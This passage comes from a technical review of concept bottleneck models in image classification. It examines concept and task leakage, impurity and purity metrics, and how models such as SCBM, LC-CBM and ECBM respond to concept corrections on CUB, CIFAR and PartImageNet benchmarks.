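| Correct probability, belly hidden | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The same probability, rounded to 0 or 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| A 0 or 1 drawn with that probability | 0.2 | 0 |

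The soft detector with the belly in view adds information its task does not require, while the detector with the belly hidden makes the best use of the photograph. Both have an excess of 0.8 bits, so mutual information alone does not distinguish them. Drawing a 0 or 1 with the correct probability, as hard CBMs do when they average over concept vectors, brings the mutual information back down to the legitimate 0.2 bits. Rounding does not, because it turns 0.76 into 1 and 0.24 into 0, which makes the belly output a copy of the breast.

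### From saliency maps to leakage scores

Two papers drew attention to leakage in 2021. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, it found that an accurate concept predictor may still rely on features that do not belong to its concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, showed that soft values let the label head exploit information about other concepts or the class. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, by Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), reports that Margeloiu and colleagues also found that concepts tend to encode extra information when the two parts of a CBM train jointly or one after the other. A head trained separately, on the true concept labels, does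 not learn to use such information.

Mutual information is hard to compute for continuous or high-dimensional representations, so researchers estimate it or use a substitute. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) uses classifiers to compute its Oracle Impurity Score. One classifier tries to predict a concept's true label from the representation of another concept, and a second tries to predict it from the other concept's true label. The score combines the differences between the two results over all pairs of concepts, which subtracts the legitimate dependence between the concepts.

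The Niche Impurity Score measures how well a concept can be predicted from the representations outside its niche, which is the set of representations most closely tied to it. Because the score uses these outside representations together, it can detect information spread over several of them. Correlated concepts can raise the score without any leakage, since the outside representations may be legitimate evidence for the concept.

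In 2025, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues and, separately, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues returned to mutual information and estimated it from samples. Both groups distinguish inter-concept leakage from task leakage. Alshami and colleagues adopted one of the Parisini group's scores for CBM-Bench, concept-to-label leakage (CTL), which measures task leakage:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y))

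Here ĉ_i is the model's output for concept i, c_i is the true label, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, which is 7.6 bits for 200 equally common species. The reported score is the average over all concepts, so it can be small even when the total leakage is large. If each of CUB's 112 concepts had a CTL of 0.01, each would leak 0.076 bits. If the leaked information did not overlap, it would add up to 8.6 bits, more than enough to identify the species.

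CBM-Bench's purity score, the average gap between a true concept's best and second-best matching detectors, measures each match by the variation of information. This is the uncertainty that remains about each of two variables once the other is known:

VI(C_i, Ĉ_j) = H(C_i | Ĉ_j) + H(Ĉ_j | C_i)

The agreement between a true concept and a detector is 1/(1 + VI), so a perfect match scores 1.

Even for unrelated concepts, perfect detectors cannot reach a purity of 1. If two unrelated concepts are each present in half of the images, the VI between one concept and the other's detector is 2 bits, so the second-best agreement is 0.33 and purity is 0.67. If the concepts share 0.2 bits of information, as in the earlier example, purity falls to 0.62. If they are unrelated but each is present in only 10% of images, purity falls to 0.48. The score therefore depends on how common and how correlated the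 concepts are, which makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. Comparisons between models on the same dataset are safer.

### What recent measurements found

Alshami and colleagues found almost no task leakage in hard CBMs on any of three datasets, and consistently more in soft ones. The hard models also had higher purity. On CUB, low task leakage in hard models is close to mathematically guaranteed, because the voted labels depend only on the species, so each true label already shares all of its information with the class. A yes-or-no output that is positive about as often as the label cannot share much more information with the class.

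Leakage is easier to see on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts, such as "fish fin", for 158 classes. A label head trained on the true concepts reached only about 12% class accuracy, because many classes have the same parts. The three hard models reached 9 to 10%, while the three soft models reached 71 to 75%, close to the 77% of a network without concepts. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the true concept labels lack, even though these models predict individual concepts with 98 to 99% accuracy. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on CUB.

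Galliamov and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by penalizing the mutual information between image and concepts, I(X; C), while rewarding information the concepts share with the class. They measured both impurity scores, where lower is better, on CUB for six kinds of model. The table shows the version of the penalty that estimates I(X; C) directly. For the last two columns, they removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the class.

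| Model | Oracle score | With penalty | Niche score | With penalty | Oracle score, half the concepts | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, parts trained separately | 3.8 | 3.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Hard CBM, parts trained together | 4.3 | 2.6 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Soft CBM, parts trained together | 4.7 | 2.0 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 3.9 | 2.7 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 14.2 | 11.1 |
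| ProbCBM | 4.3 | 2.6 | 64.2 | 59.8 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| IntCEM | 8.7 | 6.1 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 20.9 | 18.0 |

IntCEM, a version of CEM trained with simulated corrections, has the highest impurity in every column. Its concept vectors can hold more extra information than single numbers can. The penalty barely affects the separately trained hard CBM, probably because its concept predictor gets no training signal from the class, so little in its training encourages leakage.

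The Oracle scores of the jointly trained hard and soft CBMs differ by only 0.4, which is within the variation between runs. CTL differs clearly between hard and soft models, but it measures information about the class, while the Oracle score measures information about other concepts.

Removing half of the concepts raised the Oracle score far more than any difference in design did. For the jointly trained hard CBM, removing the most useful half raised the score from 4.3 to 15.7. Removing a random half raised it to 13.1, so most of the increase came from having fewer concepts, not from losing the most useful ones. When concepts are missing, the model can perform its task better if the remaining detectors also encode the missing information.

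The penalty lowers impurity scores, but possibly not for the intended reason. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the concepts in some ordinary CBMs carried less information about the image than those in the versions with the penalty. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information indiscriminately, while theirs discard only what is irrelevant. The lower impurity scores are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because how well a classifier predicts labels does not show which parts of the image the information came from.

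### Dependence as a channel for leakage

A model that represents dependence between concepts can also leak information through the combinations of concepts it draws. Suppose two concepts each have a probability of 0.5 in every image, so neither alone indicates the class. For images of class A, the model always draws both concepts or neither, and for images of class B, it always draws exactly one. The label head could assign "both" to class A, "exactly one" to class B, and "neither" to a third class. Its output, averaged over many draws, would then separate images of A from images of B, but CTL would be 0 because it examines one concept at a time.

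An SCBM with an amortised covariance matrix could carry such a code because the matrix varies from image to image. Park's LC-CBM could also carry one through its latent-class weights. The standard hard CBM lacks this channel because its concept probabilities determine the whole distribution.

Leakage of this kind can be detected by shuffling the concept labels, which destroys their connection to the class. A model that passes on only what the labels mean should then classify no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, LC-CBM and the hard CBM stayed at 1%, while SCBM reached 5%. A little information about the class evidently passed through SCBM's concepts. LC-CBM's result indicates that modelling dependence does not have to cause leakage.

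The concept loss may explain the difference. If the labels are random, their true pattern is the same for every image, and the loss penalises a model whose patterns vary. LC-CBM computes this loss exactly, whereas SCBM estimates it by sampling. The two models also differ in other ways, so the test does not isolate this cause.

The PartImageNet results are consistent with LC-CBM's. All three hard models in that comparison, the autoregressive CBM and both versions of SCBM, represent dependence between concepts, and none exceeded the 12% class accuracy that the true concepts allow. Class accuracy, unlike CTL, would have revealed leaked information encoded in combinations of concepts if the label head had learned to use it.

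### Whether leakage is harmful

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, argue that inter-concept leakage is "always undesirable", but that task leakage is useful if it is well controlled and the concept list is incomplete. They base their reasoning on a definition of interpretability, under which a model is interpretable to a user if the user, after translating the model's inputs into familiar terms, reaches the same conclusion as the model. This requires the user and the model to use each concept with the same meaning. If a model's "yellow belly" partly means "yellow breast", a user who reads the label literally may draw a different conclusion from it.

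The evidence for this claim is an example instead of an experiment. An edit to a picture of a red, edible object leaves the prediction "red" unchanged but changes "edible" to "not edible". The example does not isolate leakage, because an accurate model would respond the same way if the edit had turned an apple into a red ball. The changed prediction is a sign of leakage only if the object is still edible.

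Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of that paper, published a defence of leakage in June 2026. Real concept lists usually omit something that the class depends on, such as "scales" in a list meant to identify reptiles. A model that uses only the listed concepts then cannot be accurate. The defence therefore proposes a category of benign leakage, in which each representation Ĉ_i consists of a concept part C̄_i, which a user's correction changes, and a residual part R_i. It has two conditions:

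- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residual parts R contain everything that the image X reveals about the class beyond the true concepts C.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where "−i" means all concepts except i. The concept part adds as much information about the class as the true concept would add to the other true concepts.

Training can encourage sufficiency with an additional loss, the class loss after every concept has received its true value. With an ideal label head, this loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the class:

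H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means putting more of the missing information into the residual. The proof assumes that a correction replaces the concept part and leaves the residual intact, so it does not establish localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization comes from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

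To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga cut CUB's list to 22 concepts and trained a model with 500 unlabelled values alongside them. With the extra loss, it classified 73.3% of images correctly, compared with 47.6% for a separately trained CBM with little or no leakage. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well, scoring 93.7% and 93.9% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest label-head weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of them with the separately trained CBM, while two separately trained CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the leaky model shared 2.0. The defence concludes that claims that leakage makes models less interpretable cannot be tested unless they specify a measure, and that the usual measures do not support them.

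The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it seems. The concepts themselves are no more accurate, so the gain of 26 percentage points in class accuracy must come mainly from the 500 unlabelled values. Many small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so the largest weights may explain only a modest part of a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage also explains its predictions only partially and is less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that some leaky models stop responding usefully to corrections, and that leakage may make models less reliable on unfamiliar data.

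These results concern task leakage, which Barbiero and colleagues also accept within limits. The experiments do not measure how much one concept's representation reveals about another, so they do not test the claim about inter-concept leakage. The definition of benign leakage also does not rule out a detector that copies another concept. If the breast and belly labels always agree, the true belly label adds no information once the breast label is known, so the right-hand side of the localization condition is 0. A belly detector that copies the breast detector also adds no information, so it meets the condition.

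Calling leakage "always undesirable" is too strong if mutual information defines it. When the belly is hidden, the correct probability has an excess of 0.8 bits, and removing that excess from a soft model would mean ignoring the only evidence in the photograph. Barbiero and colleagues' objection is more convincing when the belly is visible and the detector still relies on the breast. To separate the two cases, a leakage score would have to account for which parts of the bird each photograph shows, and none of these scores does.

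## Correcting one concept and observing the others

Researchers can also test learned relations by correcting one concept and recording how the rest of the prediction changes. If a model has learned that yellow breasts and yellow bellies go together, correcting the breast color should improve its estimate of the belly color, and the model should need fewer corrections to predict the right species. These experiments use p(c_k | c_j, x) in practice. But most of them report class accuracy, which can also change for reasons unrelated to the relations between concepts.

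### How the experiments work

The user in these experiments is usually a program. It picks a concept in a test image, replaces the model's value with the annotated one, records the new class prediction, and picks another concept. On CUB, the annotated values are the voted labels, so they describe the species rather than the individual bird.

The rule for choosing the next concept is called the policy. Park compares three:

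- Random: the program reveals concepts in random order.
- Most uncertain: it reveals the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- Most informative: it reveals the concept whose true value should, on average, most reduce the model's uncertainty about the class.

Random order is the best test of propagation because no model can gain from a better choice of concepts to correct. Under the other two policies, a model that represents dependence gains from both propagation and better selection. For example, once a user has confirmed that a bird's breast is yellow, the model's uncertainty about the belly falls, and the policy selects another concept. In a model that treats concepts as independent, that uncertainty doesn't change, so the policy may select the belly next.

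Most papers summarise the results by the area under the accuracy curve, which is the average class accuracy over all steps, from no corrections to all of them. This average hides large differences between models on CUB because there are many steps. A model whose accuracy rises steadily from 70% to 100% in the first 10 of 112 corrections averages 98.7%. One that needs 20 corrections averages 97.3%, although it takes twice as much of the user's time.

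### Five corrections on CUB

Park tested four kinds of model using the same image networks and the most-uncertain policy. The CIFAR-100 averages cover only the first 100 of the dataset's 892 concepts.

| Model | CUB, no corrections | CUB, five corrections | CUB, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| SCBM, amortised | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
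| LC-CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |
| ECBM | 69.7% | – | 86.3% | 75.3% | 33.3% |

Five corrections raised accuracy on CUB by about 10 points for the independent model, 18 for SCBM and 25 for LC-CBM. The models differed by only five points at the start, so most of the final gap comes from how they respond to corrections. LC-CBM also had the highest average under the random and most-informative policies. The choice of question also matters, since SCBM with random questions reached only 76.1% after five corrections, about the same as the hard CBM with questions about uncertain concepts.

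CUB's voted labels make this task unusually easy for a model that can store species profiles. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 species, too few for CUB's 200, but the photograph has often already narrowed the choice to a handful. Each answer then rules out some of the remaining profiles, and the profile that is left determines every other concept. LC-CBM may therefore be learning which species match the answers so far rather than how the features of individual birds vary together.

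A small experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues suggests how much the voted labels help. They trained a standard CBM on 25 CUB species with all 312 attributes, using the original annotations of individual images. The model classified 39.6% of images correctly without corrections, 42.5% after up to 10 corrections per image, and 70.6% once the program could correct every concept. A few corrections therefore helped very little with these labels, although this was a single training run with a different policy and included no model with dependent concepts.

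### Smaller gains on CIFAR

The gains are smaller on the two CIFAR datasets, where concept labels vary within a class. On CIFAR-10, much of LC-CBM's lead over SCBM comes from an extra loss term that the other models in the main comparison did not have. This term trains the label head on the true concept values, which the head receives once a user has corrected every concept. Park also ran all three models with and without the term.

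| Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| SCBM, amortised | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| LC-CBM | 82.7% | 84.5% |

LC-CBM scores half a point higher than SCBM when both have the term and slightly lower when neither does. The choice of policy matters about as much as the choice of model here, since the hard CBM averaged 83.3% with the most informative questions.

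The evidence for learned dependence is stronger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With the extra term always included, increasing the number of latent classes from 1 to 200 raised the CIFAR-100 average from 44.8% to 51.2%. The same change added only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.

#### Why SCBM's accuracy dips at first

On both CIFAR datasets, SCBM becomes less accurate after the first few corrections, even though every corrected value is right. Park attributes this to SCBM's rule for turning a corrected value into a logit. When the corrected concept is very uncertain, the rule changes its logit by a large amount, which also shifts the other concepts' logits, sometimes in the wrong direction.

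Under the rule's formula, a single corrected logit moves to the edge of the 99% confidence region. The distance it moves depends on the logit's variance, not on its starting value, so confirming a correct prediction can shift the other concepts as far as correcting a wrong one. This suggests that uncertainty about the concept is not the main problem.

For example, suppose the breast logit has a mean of 4, which makes a yellow breast almost certain, and the belly logit has a mean of −1. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A user's confirmation that the breast is yellow adds almost no information, so exact conditioning would leave the probability of a yellow belly near 0.30, but SCBM's rule raises it to 0.73.

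The results under different policies for choosing concepts fit this account. SCBM classified 70.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before receiving any concept values. After it received five, accuracy rose to 71.4% when the concepts were ones it was uncertain about, but fell to 67.4% when they were chosen at random. The model would already have predicted many of the random concepts correctly and confidently.

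### The conflicting results for ECBM

Xu and colleagues designed ECBM so that a correction would spread to related concepts and improve both concept and class accuracy. At every share of corrected concepts in their 2024 experiments, ECBM did have higher concept accuracy than the CBM and CEM, but it had lower class accuracy.

The concept result is also weaker evidence of propagation than it looks. ECBM already had the highest concept accuracy on CUB before any corrections, so it could stay ahead even if correcting one concept did not improve its predictions of others. Testing for propagation requires measuring the improvement in uncorrected concepts, which the published curves do not show separately.

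Park's comparison also shows a shortfall in ECBM's class accuracy, which looks larger than in the 2024 paper. ECBM's average accuracy on CUB was 86.3%, almost 10 points below the independent model's, although ECBM was more accurate before any corrections. On CIFAR-100, its average of 33.3% was below its starting accuracy of 37.6%, so correcting concepts to their true values made its class predictions worse on average. Park does not report ECBM's concept accuracy after corrections, so the comparison does not test the 2024 claim about concepts.

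#### The robot benchmark

Skirzyński and colleagues reproduced the problem in a setting where they knew the correct rule. Their benchmark contains pictures of two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in features such as the shape of their feet and whether they have knees. In the version below, the models had exactly the seven concepts the rule depends on. The program intervened only on robots where a correction had a good chance of changing the predicted type, and all its answers were true.

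| Model | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

ECBM lost 2.3 points when given the true value of one concept and recovered only when all the concepts were correct. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.4 points, so this drop alone is not conclusive. ECBM had a similar drop, from 86.9% to 83.4%, in a second version of the task in which seven in eight robots are Glorps.

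This happens because a correction changes how ECBM predicts the class. Before a correction, ECBM predicts the robot's type from the image. Afterwards, it uses the concept values, including those that are still wrong. A standard CBM always uses the concept values, so switching to them cannot cause this kind of loss.

A control experiment separates the loss caused by the switch from the benefit of the answers. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions, but the program returned the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, so the answers contained no new information. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention, averaged over the three limits on corrections.

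| Model | Own predictions returned | True values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |

ECBM's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when the program returned the model's own predictions as interventions, and supplying the true values instead recovered only 9.6 points. CEM and ProbCBM also lost accuracy when given their own predictions, because an intervention changes the vector that represents a concept even when the concept's rounded value stays the same. CEM normally mixes a "present" and an "absent" vector, both computed from the image, and an intervention keeps only one. ProbCBM replaces a vector computed from the image with a fixed one learned in training. CEM was trained with simulated corrections and benefited well from the true values.

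The switch is so abrupt because of the settings that Skirzyński and colleagues list for ECBM, which follow the original intervention procedure. An intervention changes the weights of the class, concept and global energies from 1, 1 and 0.01 to 0, 0 and 3. Only the global energy remains, and it does not depend on the image, so the image can affect the result only through the concept and class values from which the search starts. The formula in the ECBM paper, by contrast, keeps all three energies when a concept is corrected.

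#### Why ECBM recovers so slowly on CUB

The same switch probably affects the CUB results, since Park used the official ECBM code. In the 2024 paper, removing the class network lowered ECBM's accuracy on CUB by almost 9 points, so the first correction might lower it by roughly that much. But a drop at the start cannot alone explain an average of 86.3% over as many as 112 corrections. Even if accuracy fell to 60% at once and then climbed steadily back to 100%, the climb would have to take about 77 corrections to produce that average.

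Xu and colleagues attribute ECBM's lower class accuracy partly to the strict bottlenecks of CBM and CEM, which let a few corrections have a large effect. This may be true of CBM, but CEM passes image information to its label head through its concept vectors. Their other explanation is more convincing for CEM, which was trained with simulated corrections in their experiments, while ECBM was not.

Three further causes are plausible, although none of these papers isolates them:

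- Training on corrupted concepts. The ECBM code flips 20% of the concepts in a fifth of the training examples before they reach the global network. On CUB, that is 22 of 112 concepts. A network that has learned to recognise a species despite 22 wrong values has little reason to change its answer when one value changes.
- Consistent mistakes. When ECBM gets a CUB image wrong, it gets about 10 concepts wrong on average, often perhaps because it has predicted the profile of another species. One corrected value may leave the concepts closer to the wrong profile than to the right one.
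- Poor questions. The most-uncertain policy relies on a model's probabilities, and ECBM's are less well calibrated than the hard CBM's. If ECBM is confident in its mistakes, the program will ask about other concepts first.

Returning ECBM's own predictions on CUB, as in the robot experiment, would show how much of the shortfall comes from the switch alone.

### When the user is wrong

When a user gives a wrong answer, propagation spreads the error to other concepts. If a user wrongly reports a yellow breast on a dark bird whose underside is hidden, only the breast value becomes wrong in an independent model. In the earlier example with two concept profiles, LC-CBM would also make a yellow belly more likely and a black crown less likely.

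Park simulated such users by flipping each answer with a fixed probability. The models either treated every answer as correct or accounted for the error rate. The table gives average class accuracy on CUB under the most-uncertain policy.

| Wrong answers | Treatment | Hard CBM | SCBM, amortised | LC-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trusted | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| 10% | Trusted | 92.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
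| 20% | Trusted | 83.0% | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 10% | Error rate known | 83.4% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| 20% | Error rate known | 75.5% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

The dependent models kept their lead when 10% of the answers were wrong, but lost it at 20%. All three models did badly at 20% because the program gradually replaced their own concept predictions, which are about 95% accurate, with answers that were only 80% accurate. Early answers still help, since they concern concepts the model is unsure about, but later ones mostly introduce errors.

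LC-CBM did far better when given the error rate, because it weighs each answer against the others. If four answers fit a mostly yellow bird and a fifth does not, the fifth has little effect on the profile weights.

But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of dependence, because the hard CBM used the error rate in a much cruder way. Park replaced each answer of 1 with 0.8 and each answer of 0 with 0.2, whatever the model had predicted. A hard CBM draws zeros and ones from these probabilities, so the probability that a drawn value is correct is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Using the answers unchanged would have made 80% of the values correct, which explains why using the error rate made this model worse on CUB.

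An independent model can instead combine each answer with its own prediction by Bayes' rule. If it gives a yellow breast a probability of 0.95 and the user says yes, the probability becomes

0.95 × 0.8 / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.99

If the user says no, it falls only to 0.83. Testing a hard CBM with this rule, or an LC-CBM with one latent class, would show how much of LC-CBM's gain comes from relations between concepts.

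An error rate of 20% is realistic for CUB, since the original annotators disagreed with the voted labels almost that often. But people's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over the concepts, as they are in this simulation. In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept with a language model that answered about 80% of questions correctly overall. The CBM achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have brought when it used the expert's answers, but only 11% when it used the language model's.

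The difference came almost entirely from one concept, whether the robot had knees. The CBM could not detect knees, so that concept needed correcting most often, and the language model's answers about it were no better than chance. After up to one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6% with the expert and 83.9% with the language model. When the researchers swapped only the two users' answers about knees, accuracy fell to 84.0% with the expert and rose to 88.5% with the language model. Assuming a single error rate for a user like the language model, as LC-CBM's rule does, would give too much weight to its answers about knees and too little to its answers about other concepts.

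### Adding propagation to an existing model

Raman and colleagues propose a simple algorithm that uses the similarity between every pair of concepts to fill in unknown concepts after a correction. For each uncorrected concept, it finds the q most similar concepts that the user has corrected and averages their true values. If those concepts are "yellow breast" and "yellow throat", the value of "yellow belly" becomes 1 when both are true and 0.5 when only one is. The label head then predicts the class from the known and filled-in values.

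This average does not depend on the image, so the algorithm changes a clearly visible white belly to yellow if the breast and throat are yellow. The algorithm also treats every relation as positive. Two rare bill shapes can be neighbours under Euclidean distance, so confirming a cone-shaped bill could add a dagger-shaped one. If a concept has no corrected neighbours, the algorithm's description keeps the detector's prediction, but the pseudocode uses the nearest corrected concepts, however distant.

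Besides their theorem on estimating p(c_k | c_j) from annotations, Raman and colleagues offer a second one, which limits the damage from choosing the wrong neighbour when those estimates are noisy. Let m_j be the probability that the unknown concept is present when the known concept j is, and let m* be the highest of these probabilities. If each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation ε, picking the neighbour with the highest estimate costs on average at most

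Σ_j (m* − m_j) Φ(−(m* − m_j) / (ε√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make the limit negative, and lacks the √2 that comes from comparing two noisy estimates. With two neighbours at 0.9 and 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the expected cost is at most 0.008. If the second is at 0.5 instead, the cost is almost zero, because the noise would very rarely reverse so large a gap. The theorem covers only the choice of a single best neighbour, whereas the algorithm averages several.

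Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a CEM. Using similarities taken from the annotations, it improved class accuracy on CUB when the user had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept groups. Fewer corrections give it too little information, and more leave it little to fill in. Using similarities taken from CEM's own vectors or from TCAV lowered accuracy by up to 10%. On chest X-rays, corrections had little effect with any method.

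The gain therefore comes from relations in the annotations, not from relations the CEM had learned. It was also larger for models with less training. On CUB, a model trained for 50 epochs with the algorithm did better than one trained for 100 epochs without it.

Other methods learn the update. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a module trained to revise the remaining concept predictions after each correction. Hoffmann and colleagues add a covariance module to a trained CBM, which raised average class accuracy on CUB from 95.5% to 96.8%, slightly above the 96.7% of an SCBM trained from scratch. The full SCBM was still better for the first few corrections, which matter most when a user has time to make only a few.

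Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a version of the module with simulated corrections. For each training image, they revealed several equally sized random sets of concepts and averaged the losses. This raised the average to 97.0%, and the model overtook the full SCBM in class accuracy after about 20 corrections. They note that an SCBM could be trained in the same way, so the comparison does not show that adding the module later is better.

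Park added latent classes to a CEM, which must be trained with them. Average accuracy rose from 87.5% to 99.3% on CUB and from 44.3% to 53.3% on CIFAR-100. The ordinary CEM in this comparison was not trained with corrections, and its average accuracy on CUB was lower than the hard CBM's, so the gain would probably be smaller over a CEM trained with corrections.

### Class accuracy and correct relations

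A false relation between concepts can improve class accuracy. Suppose every bird of one species has a yellow breast and 60% have a yellow belly, while no bird of another species has either. The voted labels give every member of the first species both features, and a label head trained on them may assign a bird to that species only if both are present. A user then reports a yellow breast in a photograph that hides the belly. A model that treats a yellow belly as certain will always name the right species, although it is wrong about the belly in 40% of cases. A model that correctly gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.6 will give the right species a probability of only 0.6.

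A model can also learn correct relations between concepts without classifying more accurately. In another of Park's experiments on CIFAR-10, the models learned from only 3% of the concept labels, and the program then revealed the concepts' true values in random order. After 20 corrections, LC-CBM ranked the hidden concepts better than the hard CBM did (0.933 against 0.920, where guessing gives 0.5). After 50 corrections, however, it classified fewer images correctly (87.5% against 88.5%). Both models lost accuracy when nearly all of the 143 concepts had their true values, which suggests that the fault was in the label heads rather than the relations.

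In the model of Marcou and colleagues, correcting one concept also changes the unnamed residual variables, which users cannot check. The species prediction can therefore improve through these variables even when every other named concept stays the same.

Park's score for hidden concepts comes closer to testing learned relations, but it was measured only after the corrections, so LC-CBM may already have ranked these concepts better beforehand. A more direct test would record the probability of each hidden concept's true value before and after a correction, and subtract any change that occurs when the program returns the model's own prediction. It would also require labels for individual images, because with CUB's voted labels a model can improve its predictions for every hidden concept just by identifying the species.

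Images that break the usual relations between concepts would make the test stricter. When a user confirms the yellow crown in an artificial image of a blue jay, a model should still predict a blue back if the back is visible. A model that switches to predicting the typical concepts of a yellow species would get the back wrong, even though doing so often raises its accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs.
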